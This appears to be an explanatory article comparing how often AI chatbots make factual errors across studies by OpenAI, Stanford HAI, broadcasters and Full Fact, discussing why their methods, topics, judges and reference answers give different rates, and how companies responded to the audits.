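| Source | What counts as an error | Prompts | Search | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking | A claim with any factual error | ChatGPT conversations | On | 4.5% |
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking | A reply with a major factual error | ChatGPT conversations | On | 4.8% |
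| OpenAI, GPT-4o | A reply with a major factual error | ChatGPT conversations | On | 20.6% |
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking | A wrong answer, out of all questions | SimpleQA | Off | 40% |
| Stanford HAI, six chatbots | A wrong multiple-choice answer | That day's BBC news | On | 11.9% |
| Tech Brew, four chatbots | A reply with a factual inaccuracy | News | As in the product | 20% |
| Tech Brew, four chatbots | A reply with any significant problem | News | As in the product | 45% |

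If we count only the replies that contain factual errors, the broadcasters' figure of 20% is almost the same as OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o. The match is partly luck, since the prompts and judges were different, but it suggests that the two sides' findings are closer than their headlines are.

The error rate still depends on the topics tested. The auditors chose breaking news, changing rules and viral falsehoods, whereas many ChatGPT conversations concern settled facts or need few facts. The form of the question also affects the error rate. When the Stanford researchers had chatbots answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. A drop that size across the whole audit would raise the error rate from 12% to about 28%.

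Companies often object that auditors tested the wrong product. Full Fact used developer channels because it couldn't tell which model the public apps were running. OpenAI replied that this wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google replied that the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them.

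The objections about versions and links are fair, but Google's retest proves little. Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when most of the fact checks were presumably online for Gemini to find. Gemini would not have had those fact checks when answering a user who asked on the day a false claim appeared.

The studies also differ in how they judge answers. OpenAI's automatic judge compares a claim with what it finds on the web, while the journalists in the broadcasters' study also marked sourcing and context. The Stanford audit treated the BBC's version as correct, so it counted 10% as a wrong answer about Indian sailors. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind that audit, acknowledges that some of these reference answers were approximate. In one case the BBC had written "about six million viewers", where a careful calculation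 gave an average of 4.95 million, so a chatbot that did the calculation correctly could be marked wrong.
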